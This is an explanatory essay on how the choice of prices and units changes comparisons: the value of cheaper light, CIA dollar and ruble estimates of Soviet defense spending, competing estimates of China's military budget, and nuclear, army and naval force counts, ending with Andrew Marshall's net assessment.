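The fall in the price of light can't have made people proportionally richer, because light takes a small part of their spending. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) cites an estimate that the world has spent about 0.72% of GDP on light for 300 years. Multiplying that share by the natural logarithm of the price fall gives the approximate gain in income. For a 500,000-fold fall the logarithm is 13, so the gain is about 9%. The article puts the gain from a slightly smaller fall at 90%, but its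 own numbers also multiply out to about 9%. The share may not have been constant. In the British figures, spending per person on light has roughly doubled at most since 1800, while income per person has risen 15-fold, so light must have taken a much larger share then. Even if the share had averaged 3% since 1800, a 3,000-fold price fall would have made people only about a quarter richer.

That calculation probably undercounts some of the benefit, because cheap light gave people more time in the evening to read, work or meet friends. But Nordhaus's large numbers for wages come almost entirely from the guesses about other goods, and few of those goods have changed the way light has. Bresnahan and Gordon summarize a study of early American cars, whose price, adjusted for quality and inflation, fell about 5% a year from 1906 to 1940, halving every 13 years. That was a fast fall for one product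 in its early decades. Raw foodstuffs have hardly changed, so an ordinary price index works well for them.

Bresnahan and Gordon ask readers to imagine spending $1,000 from the first Sears catalog of 1893, the last one a century later, or both. Prices rose more than tenfold in between, according to official indexes. The two economists suspect that most people would spend their first few hundred dollars at 1893 prices, on steak at 50 cents a pound and work trousers at $2.29, and the rest on the videocassette recorders of 1993. Asked how much more income a person needs today for the same standard of living, most people would probably say three, five or seven times as much. These answers support the idea that official indexes overstate inflation, but by less than the history of light would suggest.

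The answer also depends on whose tastes the economist uses, which is another case of the index number problem. A family in 1800 had no use for most of the light a modern house gives off. Valuing all of today's light at what the first candle was worth in 1800 would exaggerate the gain, and valuing it at what the last bulb is worth today would make the gain look smaller.

The same limit applies to forecasts. *Seven centuries of energy services* warns against projecting energy use from past trends, because people may eventually have enough light, or may use more of it as it gets cheaper, and new lamps can change how much energy lighting takes.

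## Soviet and Chinese military spending in two currencies

Military budgets are harder to compare across countries than national incomes, because many weapons have no market price. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) faced an extreme case in the Soviet Union, whose published defense budget hardly anyone in the West believed. In a study of the American debate of the 1970s, Walsh adds that the ruble was hard to value in dollars and that the Soviet government spread its military work across many ministries.

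The CIA mostly ignored the published Soviet budget and used a method called direct costing, described in *Russian Military Budget Expenditures*, a page on the GlobalSecurity website. Analysts estimated the number of units in each military program, such as missiles or divisions, multiplied each number by a price, and added up the results, once in dollars and once in rubles. The dollar total was what the United States would have paid for the Soviet forces, so analysts could compare it with the American budget. The ruble total, divided by Soviet output, gave the burden of defense on the Soviet economy.

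The CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967) put Soviet military and space spending that year at 20.4 billion rubles, or about $56 billion. That is about $2.75 per ruble, but the rate varied by item. Moscow's missile defense system cost 100 million rubles or $165 million ($1.65 per ruble), and interceptor aircraft cost 300 million rubles or $720 million ($2.40 per ruble). Other items must therefore have had rates above $2.75, most likely including soldiers' pay.

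### How each side can outspend the other

Suppose a soldier costs $50,000 a year in country A and 5,000 rubles in country B, while an advanced aircraft costs $50 million in A and 50 million rubles in B. Soldiers are cheaper relative to aircraft in B than in A, and each country buys more of what is relatively cheap at home.

| | Country A | Country B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 2 million | 4 million | 2 |
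| Aircraft | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Cost of both at A's prices | $200 billion | $250 billion | 1.25 |
| Cost of both at B's prices | 110 billion rubles | 70 billion rubles | 0.64 |

B outspends A by 25% in dollars, and A outspends B by 57% in rubles. The exchange rate plays no part, because each row prices both forces in one currency. The result depends on how much weight each price list gives to soldiers. If *s* is the share of soldiers in the cost of A's forces, then

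B ÷ A = 2*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*).

At A's prices, soldiers account for half the cost of A's military, and B's spending is 1.25 times A's. At B's prices, soldiers account for an eleventh of that cost, and the ratio is 0.64. B leads whenever soldiers' share is above a third. Each country looks relatively larger at the other's prices because those prices are high for the things it has most of. This is the index number problem, and neither ratio is wrong. Economists often take the geometric mean of the two, here 0.89, but it is a compromise rather than a measurement.

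### Holzman's objection

The CIA estimated that Soviet defense activities in 1979 cost about 50% more than American ones when measured in dollars and about 30% more when measured in rubles. Advocates of a larger American defense budget usually quoted the dollar figure.

The economist Franklyn Holzman argued in 1980 that these figures didn't show that the Soviets were outspending the United States. The Soviet Union had about twice as many people in uniform, mostly poorly paid conscripts, and the dollar method valued them at the pay of American volunteers. An American pay raise therefore increased estimated Soviet spending. In the example above, raising the pay of A's soldiers to $60,000 a year increases B's lead in dollars from 25% to 32%, even though neither army changes.

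Holzman also thought the CIA's two ratios, 1.5 and 1.3, were suspiciously close. The index number problem should have made a large difference between economies as different as the American and Soviet ones, but the ratios are only 15% apart. Holzman suspected that the CIA had set ruble prices for advanced American weapons far too low, since Soviet factories could have made some of them only at enormous cost, or not at all. Higher ruble prices would have reduced the Soviet lead and might have reversed it. Holzman also objected that the comparison left out allies, since America's spent much more than the Soviet Union's.

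The CIA answered that its dollar totals measured the size of the Soviet effort, not how well the forces would fight. It also pointed out that the Soviets led in both currencies, so the choice of currency hadn't produced the lead. The second point holds only if the ruble prices were about right. The argument continued until the end of the Cold War, and *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham 2024) cites a 1990 exchange between Holzman and James Steiner. It also notes that the CIA prepared three estimates of Soviet spending for different questions, such as whether the Soviet Union could fight foreign wars or control its own population.

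### The same forces at twice the price

The CIA had already made one large mistake about ruble prices. Until 1976 it estimated that defense took 6% to 8% of Soviet output. A NATO paper put the share at about 9% for 1967. It also reported an American calculation that the Soviet defense effort would have cost about 80% as much as the American one at American prices, while the Soviet economy was about 45% as large.

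These numbers are hard to reconcile. The United States was also spending about 9% of its output on defense, so the same share of an economy 45% as large should have bought about 45% of the American effort. To reach 80%, Soviet military goods had to cost only about 56% as much, relative to other goods, as they did in the United States. Cheap conscripts could explain part of that difference. The other possibility was that Soviet weapons cost far more rubles than the analysts thought.

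In 1975 Graham, the departing head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, agreed with Senator William Proxmire that the earlier estimates had been wrong and that the Soviets had been spending 15% all along. The next year the CIA raised its own estimate to between 11% and 13%. Most of the increase came from new information about ruble prices. The CIA's estimates of the Soviet forces and their cost in dollars stayed about the same.

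The 1967 briefing put Soviet defense spending that year at 20.4 billion rubles. The CIA's later *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending Trends and Prospects* revised the 1967 figure to 40 to 45 billion, in 1970 prices and on a broad definition of defense. If the forces were still worth $56 billion, a ruble of defense spending bought about $1.30 worth of forces rather than $2.75. The choice of definition mattered much less, since a narrower one that matched American budget categories still gave 35 to 40 billion rubles.

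The CIA's estimate of the Soviet military burden doubled because the agency learned that Soviet weapons factories were much less efficient than it had believed, not because of a military buildup. In April 1975 the CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* had concluded that Soviet leaders did not act as though cost were a major factor in their military decisions. The revision strengthened that conclusion, because the leaders were accepting about twice the cost that the analysts had in mind.

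Even the defense burden, the share of output spent on the military, depends on whose prices the analyst uses. The CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* cites estimates of the Soviet burden of 8% in ruble prices and 11% in dollar prices. A high burden also doesn't necessarily mean high spending, as the Heritage Foundation's *Assessing Defense Spending* noted at the time. For 1983, the CIA put the Soviet burden at 14% of output and the American one at 7%, but estimated that Soviet programs cost $235 billion, only 15% more than American ones.

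The CIA later cut its estimate of Soviet growth too. Its *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) put growth in spending at 4% to 5% a year from 1970 to 1976. In 1983 the agency concluded that growth since 1976 had been only about 2% a year and that weapons purchases had hardly grown at all. The Soviet lead in dollars fell from about 50% in 1979 to 15% in 1983, partly for this reason and partly because American spending rose quickly.

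The end of the Soviet Union did not settle how much it had spent on defense. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a defense budget of 77.3 billion rubles, almost four times the previously published figure but only a little over half of what the CIA's burden estimates implied. A year later he put defense spending at 18% of national income. Military factories had bought materials at artificially low prices, so Soviet officials may not have known the full cost. Two former CIA analysts who reviewed the record in the 1990s found that the agency's counts of forces had held up better than its ruble prices. Harrison's *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* later returned to the question with new evidence from the end of the Brezhnev era.

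### China's budget and what it leaves out

*Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* (Beaver, 2024) argues that the United States should train economists to estimate China's military spending as the CIA did the Soviet Union's. Today's analysts have an easier starting point than the CIA had, because China publishes a defense budget that outsiders consider incomplete but not fictional. They add what it omits and then convert the total into dollars.

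China's official military budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan, or $276.7 billion, according to CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*. The budget rose 7% in yuan but 13% in dollars, from $244.8 billion, because the yuan was worth more against the dollar when China announced the budget than a year earlier.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) estimates that, at market exchange rates, China spent $336 billion on its military in 2025 and the United States spent $954 billion, or 2.8 times as much. SIPRI's total for China is higher than the official one because it includes items such as the paramilitary People's Armed Police, the coast guard's military activities, and some pensions and construction. SIPRI no longer adds arms imports or the earnings of military-owned businesses (SIPRI 2021).

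The United States outspent China 3.2 to 1 in 2024, and part of the change since then also reflects what is counted as military spending. SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor, and American spending fell 7.5% in 2025, mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine that year.

Fravel and colleagues separate scope from price more carefully than most. For China in 2024, they start with the official $232 billion, which rises to $333 billion when they add omitted items at market exchange rates and to $471 billion when they also adjust for Chinese prices. For the United States, they start with the Defense Department's $846 billion and add veterans' benefits and the Coast Guard, because the Chinese total includes the equivalents, for a total of $1,229 billion. The table shows China's spending as a share of America's for each combination.

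| Chinese total | US Defense Department only | US with veterans and Coast Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Official budget, market rates | 27% | 19% |
| With omitted items, market rates | 39% | 27% |
| With omitted items, Chinese prices | 56% | 38% |

If analysts count more kinds of spending for both countries, China's share stays at 27%. If they do so only for China, it rises to 39%. Adjusting for prices multiplies the share by 1.4, and leaving out the additional American items multiplies it by almost 1.5, so doing both roughly doubles it.

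Even when the scopes match, the comparison depends on whether to count veterans' benefits. These are 30% of the wider American total, and much of that money pays for past wars. Fravel and colleagues reply that the benefits help the American military attract and keep good people. Excluding them, along with the matching Chinese pensions and family support, would put China's share at about 46%.

### Why the estimates run from a third to near parity

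The highest well-known estimate of China's military spending comes from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank. Eaglen explains in *China's Hidden Military Spending* how the institute reached $711 billion for 2022, or 96% of the Pentagon's budget. Adjusting the official $229 billion for Chinese prices raised it to $549 billion, and including omitted items added another $162 billion. The price adjustment accounts for two-thirds of the increase, mostly because it raised the figure for soldiers' pay from $68 billion to $293 billion.

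| Estimate | Year | Effect of adjusting for prices | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI | 2025 | none | 35% |
| Fravel and colleagues | 2024 | × 1.4 | 36–38% |
| Robertson | 2023 paper | × 1.6 | 59% |
| Johns Hopkins | 2020 | × 1.9 | 66% |
| AEI | 2022 | × 2.4 | 96% |

Peter Robertson converts military budgets with a "military PPP" (purchasing power parity), a rate built from the prices armies pay. *Why military purchasing power parity matters*, published by VoxEU, averages skill-adjusted relative wages, relative equipment prices, and an economy-wide PPP rate for operations. On this measure, China's 2019 military budget was 1.62 times its value at market exchange rates. *The Military Rise of China* (Robertson, 2023) finds nearly the same factor and puts China's military spending at 59% of the United States'.

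The Johns Hopkins estimate comes from *Estimating Foreign Military Investment* (Yerger, Hodgins and Ma 2024), a study from the university's Applied Physics Laboratory. The researchers first add 262 billion yuan of military research that they think other estimates miss. About 105 billion of it is at universities, where they assume that between a tenth and a half of each university's research budget is military, depending on how closely an Australian think tank links the university to defense. They then convert the total at 3.67 yuan per dollar, rather than the market rate of 6.9, to get about $500 billion. They say the conversion rate matters far more than the added research.

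### Soldiers and equipment

The exchange rate for soldiers is lower than the market rate in every estimate, but by very different amounts. Robertson's 2019 study used 1.2 yuan per dollar, and Yerger and colleagues use 1.87. Fravel and colleagues calculated a rate of 2.7 from actual salaries, about $2,730 a month for an American sergeant and 7,300 yuan for a Chinese one, so they think Robertson's figure more than doubled China's advantage. Robertson has since revised the estimates downward.

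A PPP rate compares the prices of similar goods, but a Chinese conscript serving two years may not be similar to an American professional soldier. Holzman made the same objection about Soviet conscripts. Robertson and Yerger and colleagues try to correct for the difference in quality with years of schooling, which seems a weak stand-in for military training.

The rate for equipment is more contentious. World Bank surveys found that machinery and equipment worth a dollar in the United States cost 9.9 yuan in China in 2021, when the market rate was 6.45. War on the Rocks' *China's Defense Spending* (2024) uses this newer survey to update the estimate by Fravel and colleagues from $471 billion to $474 billion. Yerger and colleagues use 4.78 yuan per dollar, arguing that China makes most of its weapons at home with cheaper labor. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024), in *China Defense Spending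 Estimate Method*, put equipment at 37.2% of the official budget, or about 620 billion yuan in 2024. That is $67 billion at 9.3 yuan per dollar, the rate from the survey they first used, and $130 billion at 4.78.

The next table changes only the equipment rate in the Johns Hopkins estimate.

| Rate for equipment | Yuan per dollar | China's total for 2020 | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yerger and colleagues | 4.78 | $498 billion | 66% |
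| Market rate | 6.9 | $426 billion | 56% |
| World Bank survey for 2021 | 9.9 | $366 billion | 48% |

Neither side knows what a Chinese destroyer costs. The World Bank's category covers mining machines, computers and motor vehicles, and Yerger and colleagues used American purchases to guess which Chinese weapons compete with imports. Fravel and colleagues make a good case that jet engines and advanced chips are expensive for China, because it must import them or spend heavily to develop its own. The case is weaker for warships, since China's shipyards also build merchant ships cheaply. Relative costs probably differ by weapon, as they did for the Soviet missile defenses and interceptors of 1967.

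The same corrections lower the AEI figure to roughly $520 billion. Valuing soldiers by the sergeants' salaries removes about $110 billion, and using the World Bank's equipment rate removes about $80 billion. If the American total for 2022 also included veterans and the Coast Guard, in the same proportion as in 2024, it would be about $1,080 billion. China's spending would then be 48% of the American total, half of the original 96%. Widening the American total matters slightly more than correcting the Chinese figure, and on its own it lowers the share to 66%.

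### American forces in yuan

Analysts usually price Chinese forces in dollars and seldom price American forces in yuan. The two-good example implies that China's military spending should look smaller relative to America's in yuan than in dollars, and the Johns Hopkins figures can be used to check this.

| 2020 | United States | China | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| In dollars, at US prices | $757 billion | $545 billion | 72% |
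| In yuan, at Chinese prices | 2,970 billion | 1,830 billion | 62% |

Yerger and colleagues' figure of 66% falls between the two because their formula averages the American and Chinese budget shares. The choice of prices changes the result by ten percentage points but doesn't change which country leads. With the World Bank's equipment rate, the range would be wider, from 59% in dollars to 42% in yuan, because American forces have a lot of equipment that would be expensive in China.

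Fravel and colleagues also object that price adjustments add most to the "least lethal" part of the budget, which makes low wages look like a military advantage. They would accept market rates for the whole budget as the simplest choice. Eaglen argues that equal budgets would not give equal strength around Taiwan, because China can concentrate its forces near home while the United States spreads its forces across several regions. Robertson agrees that spending measures what goes into a military and not its power, whichever exchange rate an analyst uses.

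For 2026, Fravel and colleagues' method gives roughly the same answer as for 2024. If the items China omits from its official budget have grown as fast as that budget, its total spending is about 2.74 trillion yuan, or $540 billion at their updated average rate of about 5.05 yuan per dollar. CSIS expects the United States to spend nearly $1.09 trillion on defense and related items in fiscal 2026, and adding the 2024 figures for veterans and the Coast Guard brings that to about $1.47 trillion. China's total would be 37% of the US total, or 27% at the market exchange rate. President Trump has asked for $1.54 trillion for 2027. If Congress approved all of it and China's budget grew another 7%, China's spending would fall to about 30% of the US total at the 5.05 rate.

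## Counting missiles, divisions and ships

Analysts who distrust dollar and ruble prices can count the weapons instead, but they still have to choose what to count. In the 1970s an American analyst could put either superpower ahead in nuclear arms, depending on whether they compared missiles, warheads, payload or explosive power.

### Who led in 1972

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) with an Interim Agreement that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. A launcher is a silo on land or a launch tube on a submarine. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the starting levels as 1,054 silos and 656 tubes for the United States, and 1,618 silos and 740 tubes for the Soviet Union. The Soviets led by 2,358 launchers to 1,710, or about 1.4 to 1.

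Some of the Soviet launchers were still under construction. An American intelligence estimate hosted by The Black Vault counted 1,527 silos and 516 tubes in operation that October, which cuts the Soviet lead to 1.2 to 1. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), written in Henry Kissinger's office for the Moscow summit, counted about 450 American B-52s and 190 Soviet heavy bombers. Adding these bombers nearly eliminates the lead, with 2,233 Soviet delivery vehicles and 2,160 American ones.

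The United States was far ahead in warheads, with about 5,700 to the Soviet Union's 2,500 in mid-1972, according to figures published by the Pentagon. In 1970 it had begun to deploy MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. The Soviets followed about five years later.

Throw weight is the weight of warheads and related equipment that a missile can carry. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and had up to 120% more total throw weight, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*. But the CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976) found a rough balance from the early 1970s once it added what bombers could carry. A fleet of 450 B-52s, each with four 1,068-kilogram bombs, would carry about 1.9 million kilograms.

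| Unit, early 1970s | Soviet ÷ American | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers, including those under construction | 1.4 | Soviet Union |
| Working launchers plus heavy bombers | 1.03 | nearly level |
| Warheads | 0.44 | United States |
| Missile throw weight | up to 2.2 | Soviet Union |
| Missile throw weight plus bomber payload | about 1 | nearly level |

The Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in explosive power at about this time. Analysts usually adjusted yield, because a bomb with twice the yield doesn't destroy twice the area. The CIA calculated "equivalent megatonnage" by raising each weapon's yield in megatons to the power of 2/3 if it was below one megaton and 1/2 if it was above. In May 1972, Kissinger's office claimed an American lead in equivalent megatonnage, but the CIA later wrote that the Soviets had overcome that lead by the early 1970s.

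Comparing two missiles shows how much the adjustments matter. Time magazine reported that the Soviet SS-9 carried one 25-megaton warhead that could land within half a mile of its target, while the American Minuteman III carried three warheads, totaling 0.6 megatons, that could land within a quarter of a mile. The last row shows the ability to destroy a hardened target such as a silo, using the CIA's formula of yield to the power of 2/3 divided by the square of the miss distance.

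| | SS-9 | Minuteman III | SS-9 ÷ Minuteman III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Megatons | 25 | 0.6 | 42 |
| Equivalent megatons | 5 | 1.03 | 4.9 |
| Hard-target measure | 34 | 16 | 2.1 |

The SS-9 leads the Minuteman III by 42 to 1 in raw megatons, but by only about 2 to 1 on a measure of ability to destroy hardened targets, which also counts accuracy. On that measure, halving the miss distance helps as much as multiplying the yield by eight. Time reported that the Soviets needed three SS-9s to hit the same targets as one Minuteman III. Most Soviet missiles were much smaller than the SS-9, and the United States led on the hard-target measure across all missiles until at least 1976.

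The date when the Soviet Union overtook the United States also depended on the unit. Santa Fe Corporation's *Measures and Trends U.S. and U.S.S.R. Strategic Force Effectiveness* (1978), a report for the Defense Nuclear Agency, compared the two countries' forces on thirteen measures. The Soviets took the lead in the throw weight of land-based missiles in 1967, in land-based launchers in 1969, in all delivery vehicles in 1972 and in submarine launchers in 1973. The report projected that they would lead in missiles with MIRVs by 1984 but still trail in total warheads in 1986.

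The Harvard professor Paul Doty joked that American hawks argued in terms of throw weight and doves in terms of warheads. The dispute was partly about what the weapons were for. According to the OSD Historical Office, James Schlesinger, then defense secretary, called the submarine-launched Poseidon "not a very good weapon" because its small warheads could not destroy Soviet silos. That objection is strong if the aim is to destroy an enemy's missiles before launch, but much weaker if the aim is to have enough warheads survive an attack to destroy the enemy's cities in return.

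### What a limit on launchers left open

The Interim Agreement did not limit warheads or bombers. By the mid-1970s the United States had 550 Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each and 504 other land-based missiles with one each, for a total of 2,154 warheads in 1,054 silos. It converted 31 of its 41 submarines to carry 16 Poseidon missiles each, with about ten warheads per missile. This gave its submarine force roughly 5,100 warheads in 656 tubes. The same 1,710 launchers could carry more than 7,200 separately aimed warheads.

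The Soviets did the same a few years later. Norris and Cochran (1997) estimate in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* that Soviet strategic warheads rose from 2,550 in 1972 to 7,488 in 1980. By the Pentagon's lower count, the American lead in warheads shrank from 2.3:1 in 1972 to 1.3:1 at the start of 1981.

The United States had begun deploying MIRVs two years before the agreement, so the agreement didn't cause the first ones. But it limited launchers and not the number of warheads on each, much as later export rules limited chip speed and not memory bandwidth. Kissinger's office presented this as an advantage, because the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers and was already putting more warheads on the ones it had.

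Negotiators had chosen launchers largely because satellites could count them. The United States had proposed limits on testing and deploying MIRVs. The Soviets wanted limits on producing and deploying them, and refused the on-site inspections needed to check compliance. In 1974 the two governments agreed in outline on a new limit of 2,400 delivery vehicles, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs, but they did not cap the number of warheads on each missile.

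Critics and defenders of the 1972 agreement also judged it against different baselines. Hoeber (1972), in *SALT I*, objected to "codified Soviet superiority" and feared its effect on America's allies. Kissinger's office answered that the Soviets were building eight or nine missile submarines a year and, without an agreement, could have had more than 1,000 submarine missiles within five years instead of the 950 it allowed. A critique in an archive published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) complained that such arguments used a presumed future as the baseline and ignored the levels at the start of the talks.

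Some intelligence projections of the Soviet buildup were too high. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* reports that they gave the Soviets as many as 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles alone by the mid-1980s. Norris and Cochran put the whole Soviet strategic force, including submarines and bombers, at just under 10,000 warheads in 1985.

### The missile gap

The "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 was an overestimate of the number of Soviet missiles. After the Soviets tested a long-range missile in August 1957, American intelligence expected them to have hundreds within a few years, and John Kennedy warned of the danger in his presidential campaign. In September 1961 the CIA and other agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25.

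Changing the unit would not have made the forecast correct. Portland State University's *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962* lists 156 American long-range land-based missiles against 44 Soviet ones, 1,300 strategic bombers against 155, and over 6,000 warheads against about 300. The United States led by at least 3.5 to 1 in each.

### How large is a division?

Counts of army divisions also alarmed Western governments. In the early 1960s NATO planners commonly estimated that the Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, compared with about 25 for NATO in central Europe. That 7 to 1 ratio made a defense without nuclear weapons look hopeless.

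Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith worked on the problem in the Pentagon's systems analysis office and described it in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?*. They belonged to a group of young analysts who, according to American Heritage's *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, applied statistics to questions the services had settled by intuition and bargaining. The analysts asked how the Soviet army could get 175 divisions out of roughly 2 million soldiers when the American army got about 16 out of nearly 1 million. Dividing each army's total soldiers by its number of divisions gives about 11,400 per Soviet division and about 60,000 per American division.

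Part of the answer was that many Soviet divisions had officers and some equipment but few troops until the country mobilized. Even the full-strength ones were smaller than American divisions and had fewer support troops. Equipping 175 divisions to the American standard would also have required far more spending on weapons than the Soviet economy could plausibly support.

By the analysts' estimates, the Soviet Union had 19% as many soldiers per division as the United States. If every NATO army had matched the American figure, the Soviet lead of 7 to 1 in divisions would have been 7 × 0.19, or about 1.3 to 1, in soldiers. This ratio overstates NATO's numbers, because European armies had fewer soldiers per division than the American army. But the Soviets could not send all 175 divisions to central Europe, because some of their forces had to guard the border with China and the rest of the country.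 Enthoven and Smith concluded that the two alliances had roughly equal numbers of soldiers in central Europe.

Counting soldiers also leaves out a division's tanks and artillery, which matter as much as its size. In the 1970s the US Army developed a way to score divisions by their weapons. It rated each weapon relative to a standard weapon of its type, multiplied the rating by a weight for that type, and added up the results. Dividing the total by the score of an American armored division gave the division's strength in "armored division equivalents".

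The weights came largely from officers' judgment, and they could determine which side appeared stronger. Suppose side A has 1,000 tanks and 400 antitank missile launchers, and side B has 800 tanks and 1,000 launchers. If a tank counts as 1 and a launcher as 0.2, A leads by 1,080 to 1,000. If a launcher counts as 0.5, B leads by 1,300 to 1,200. The two sides are equal when a launcher counts as a third of a tank. A launcher is probably worth more to an army defending prepared positions than to one attacking across open ground, so no single weight suits both.

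Critics also objected that adding weapons together assumes that one kind can replace another. An army's score can rise when it buys more tanks, even if it lacks the infantry to protect them or the trucks to supply them. Using a different standard division doesn't change the ratio between the two sides, but it can confuse comparisons between studies. For example, the same minimum force for defending central Europe was about 27 divisions by one standard and about 34 by another.

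### The American and Chinese navies

In its December 2024 report on China's military, the Pentagon counted more than 370 Chinese warships and support ships, and expected 395 by the end of 2025 and 435 by 2030. The US Navy had 296 ships in late 2024, and its plans implied about 294 in 2030.

| | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships, 2025 (US figure from late 2024) | 395 | 296 | 1.3 |
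| Ships projected for 2030 | 435 | 294 | 1.5 |
| Vertical missile tubes on surface warships, end of 2024 | about 4,300 | about 8,400 | 0.5 |

The tube figures come from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. The American fleet is also roughly twice as large by total tonnage. A large American aircraft carrier displaces about 100,000 tons and a small Chinese corvette about 1,500, so one carrier weighs as much as about 67 corvettes, but each vessel counts as one ship. Ship counts also depend on which vessels are included, and the Pentagon's Chinese total leaves out about 60 small missile boats.

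The forecast depends on the unit counted. China's lead in ships is forecast to widen from 1.3 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1 by 2030, but the United States could keep its lead in missile tubes until the mid-2030s. If the United States retires nine cruisers with 122 tubes each over five years and adds two destroyers a year with 96 each, it loses about 1,100 tubes and gains 960, so its total hardly changes. If China adds 400 tubes a year, roughly five destroyers' worth, it catches up in about ten years. China would probably take longer to catch up in tonnage, because much of the American total is in carriers and large supply ships, which China has only begun to build in numbers.

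None of these totals measures the forces that would be available in a war over Taiwan. The US Navy has long aimed to keep about 60% of its fleet in the Pacific, which would be about 5,000 of its tubes. If a third of those ships were at sea when a war began, they would have about 1,700 tubes, while most of China's 4,300 would be close to home. China would then lead in available tubes, even though the US has more in total. More American ships would arrive over the following weeks, and allies might join them, but China also has land-based missiles and aircraft, which ship counts leave out. Tubes are also useful only when loaded, and American ships generally have to return to port to reload.

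### Marshall's argument

In *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966), Andrew Marshall, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, which did research mainly for the US Air Force, argued that a country has military power only relative to a particular opponent in a particular conflict. He called tables of soldiers, aircraft and ships "an evasion of the problem" because they don't show what one country's forces could do against another's. The Diplomat's *Problems of Estimating Military Power Revisited* (2015) applied the same criticism to writing about Asian militaries.

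Distance was one of Marshall's main reasons. A force that can't get fuel and ammunition to the battlefield adds nothing there, however large it is. Marshall described an attempt to map this for Asia by drawing lines along which the United States or China could support a given number of units with existing transport. The two countries could support equal numbers surprisingly far inside the continent, even near India's northern border. A similar map for today's navies would be more useful than a ranking of fleets.

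Marshall also doubted that if country A is stronger than B, and B is stronger than C, then A must be stronger than C. A might be able to blockade B, and B to invade C, while C could still hold off A. If so, no single number could rank all three, because A's number would have to be higher than C's.

Equal forces don't guarantee an equal result either. Marshall's example was 1940, when Germany quickly defeated French and British armies that matched it in numbers and equipment. Planners still assumed that matching an opponent's forces would keep them safe. If an opponent bought bombers, they wanted more bombers, when better air defenses might have helped more. Arms control proposals nearly always aimed at equal numbers. At a 1958 conference on preventing surprise attacks, the Soviets wanted to watch ground forces and the West wanted to watch missiles. Marshall suggested that each side could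 have watched what it feared most, but nobody at the conference proposed this.

Marshall thought the best available method was to choose several possible conflicts, estimate both sides' forces and calculate the likely outcome of each. The results depended on the weight given to each conflict, and the calculations assumed that both sides fought equally well. Estimating an opponent's future forces was even harder. Military services compete for money and protect old programs, but forecasters usually treated a government as one rational planner. Marshall judged that nobody understood the services' behavior well enough to forecast more than four or five years ahead.

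### Net assessment and its critics

Marshall got the chance to try something better in 1973, when he became the first director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which he ran until 2015. The Lexington Institute's *Time For A New Military Net Assessment* describes the office's purpose as examining the balance between the West and the Soviet bloc.

A net assessment typically took one area of competition, such as central Europe or the war at sea, and compared how the two sides would fight there. It covered training, doctrine, supply and allies as well as weapons, and followed trends over many years. Analysts also studied how Soviet planners judged the balance, since that judgment would determine whether they were deterred. They were looking for strengths and weaknesses that didn't show up in counts. In a table of delivery vehicles, for example, an American bomber counts as one, but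 the bombers also made the Soviets pay for air defenses along an enormous border.

The usual objection to net assessment is that outsiders can't check the results. The office kept most of its work secret and used no fixed formula that another team could rerun. Many of the assessments were about a war in Europe that never happened, so nobody knows whether they were right. Launcher counts had serious faults, but a satellite photograph could show that one was wrong. Schutte's *Casting Net Assessment* describes Marshall's circle as an "epistemic community", a network of experts with shared ideas. That network probably helped the method spread, but it also meant that many of the people qualified to judge an assessment had learned the method from the people who wrote it.

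The objection applies less to an assessment's dated predictions, such as how many missiles an opponent will have in five years. Predictions about the outcome of wars can be tested only when a war occurs, and no method has done well in the few tests so far. Before the 1991 war with Iraq, many published forecasts, including some from detailed models of that conflict, put American deaths in the thousands, but fewer than 150 Americans died in combat.
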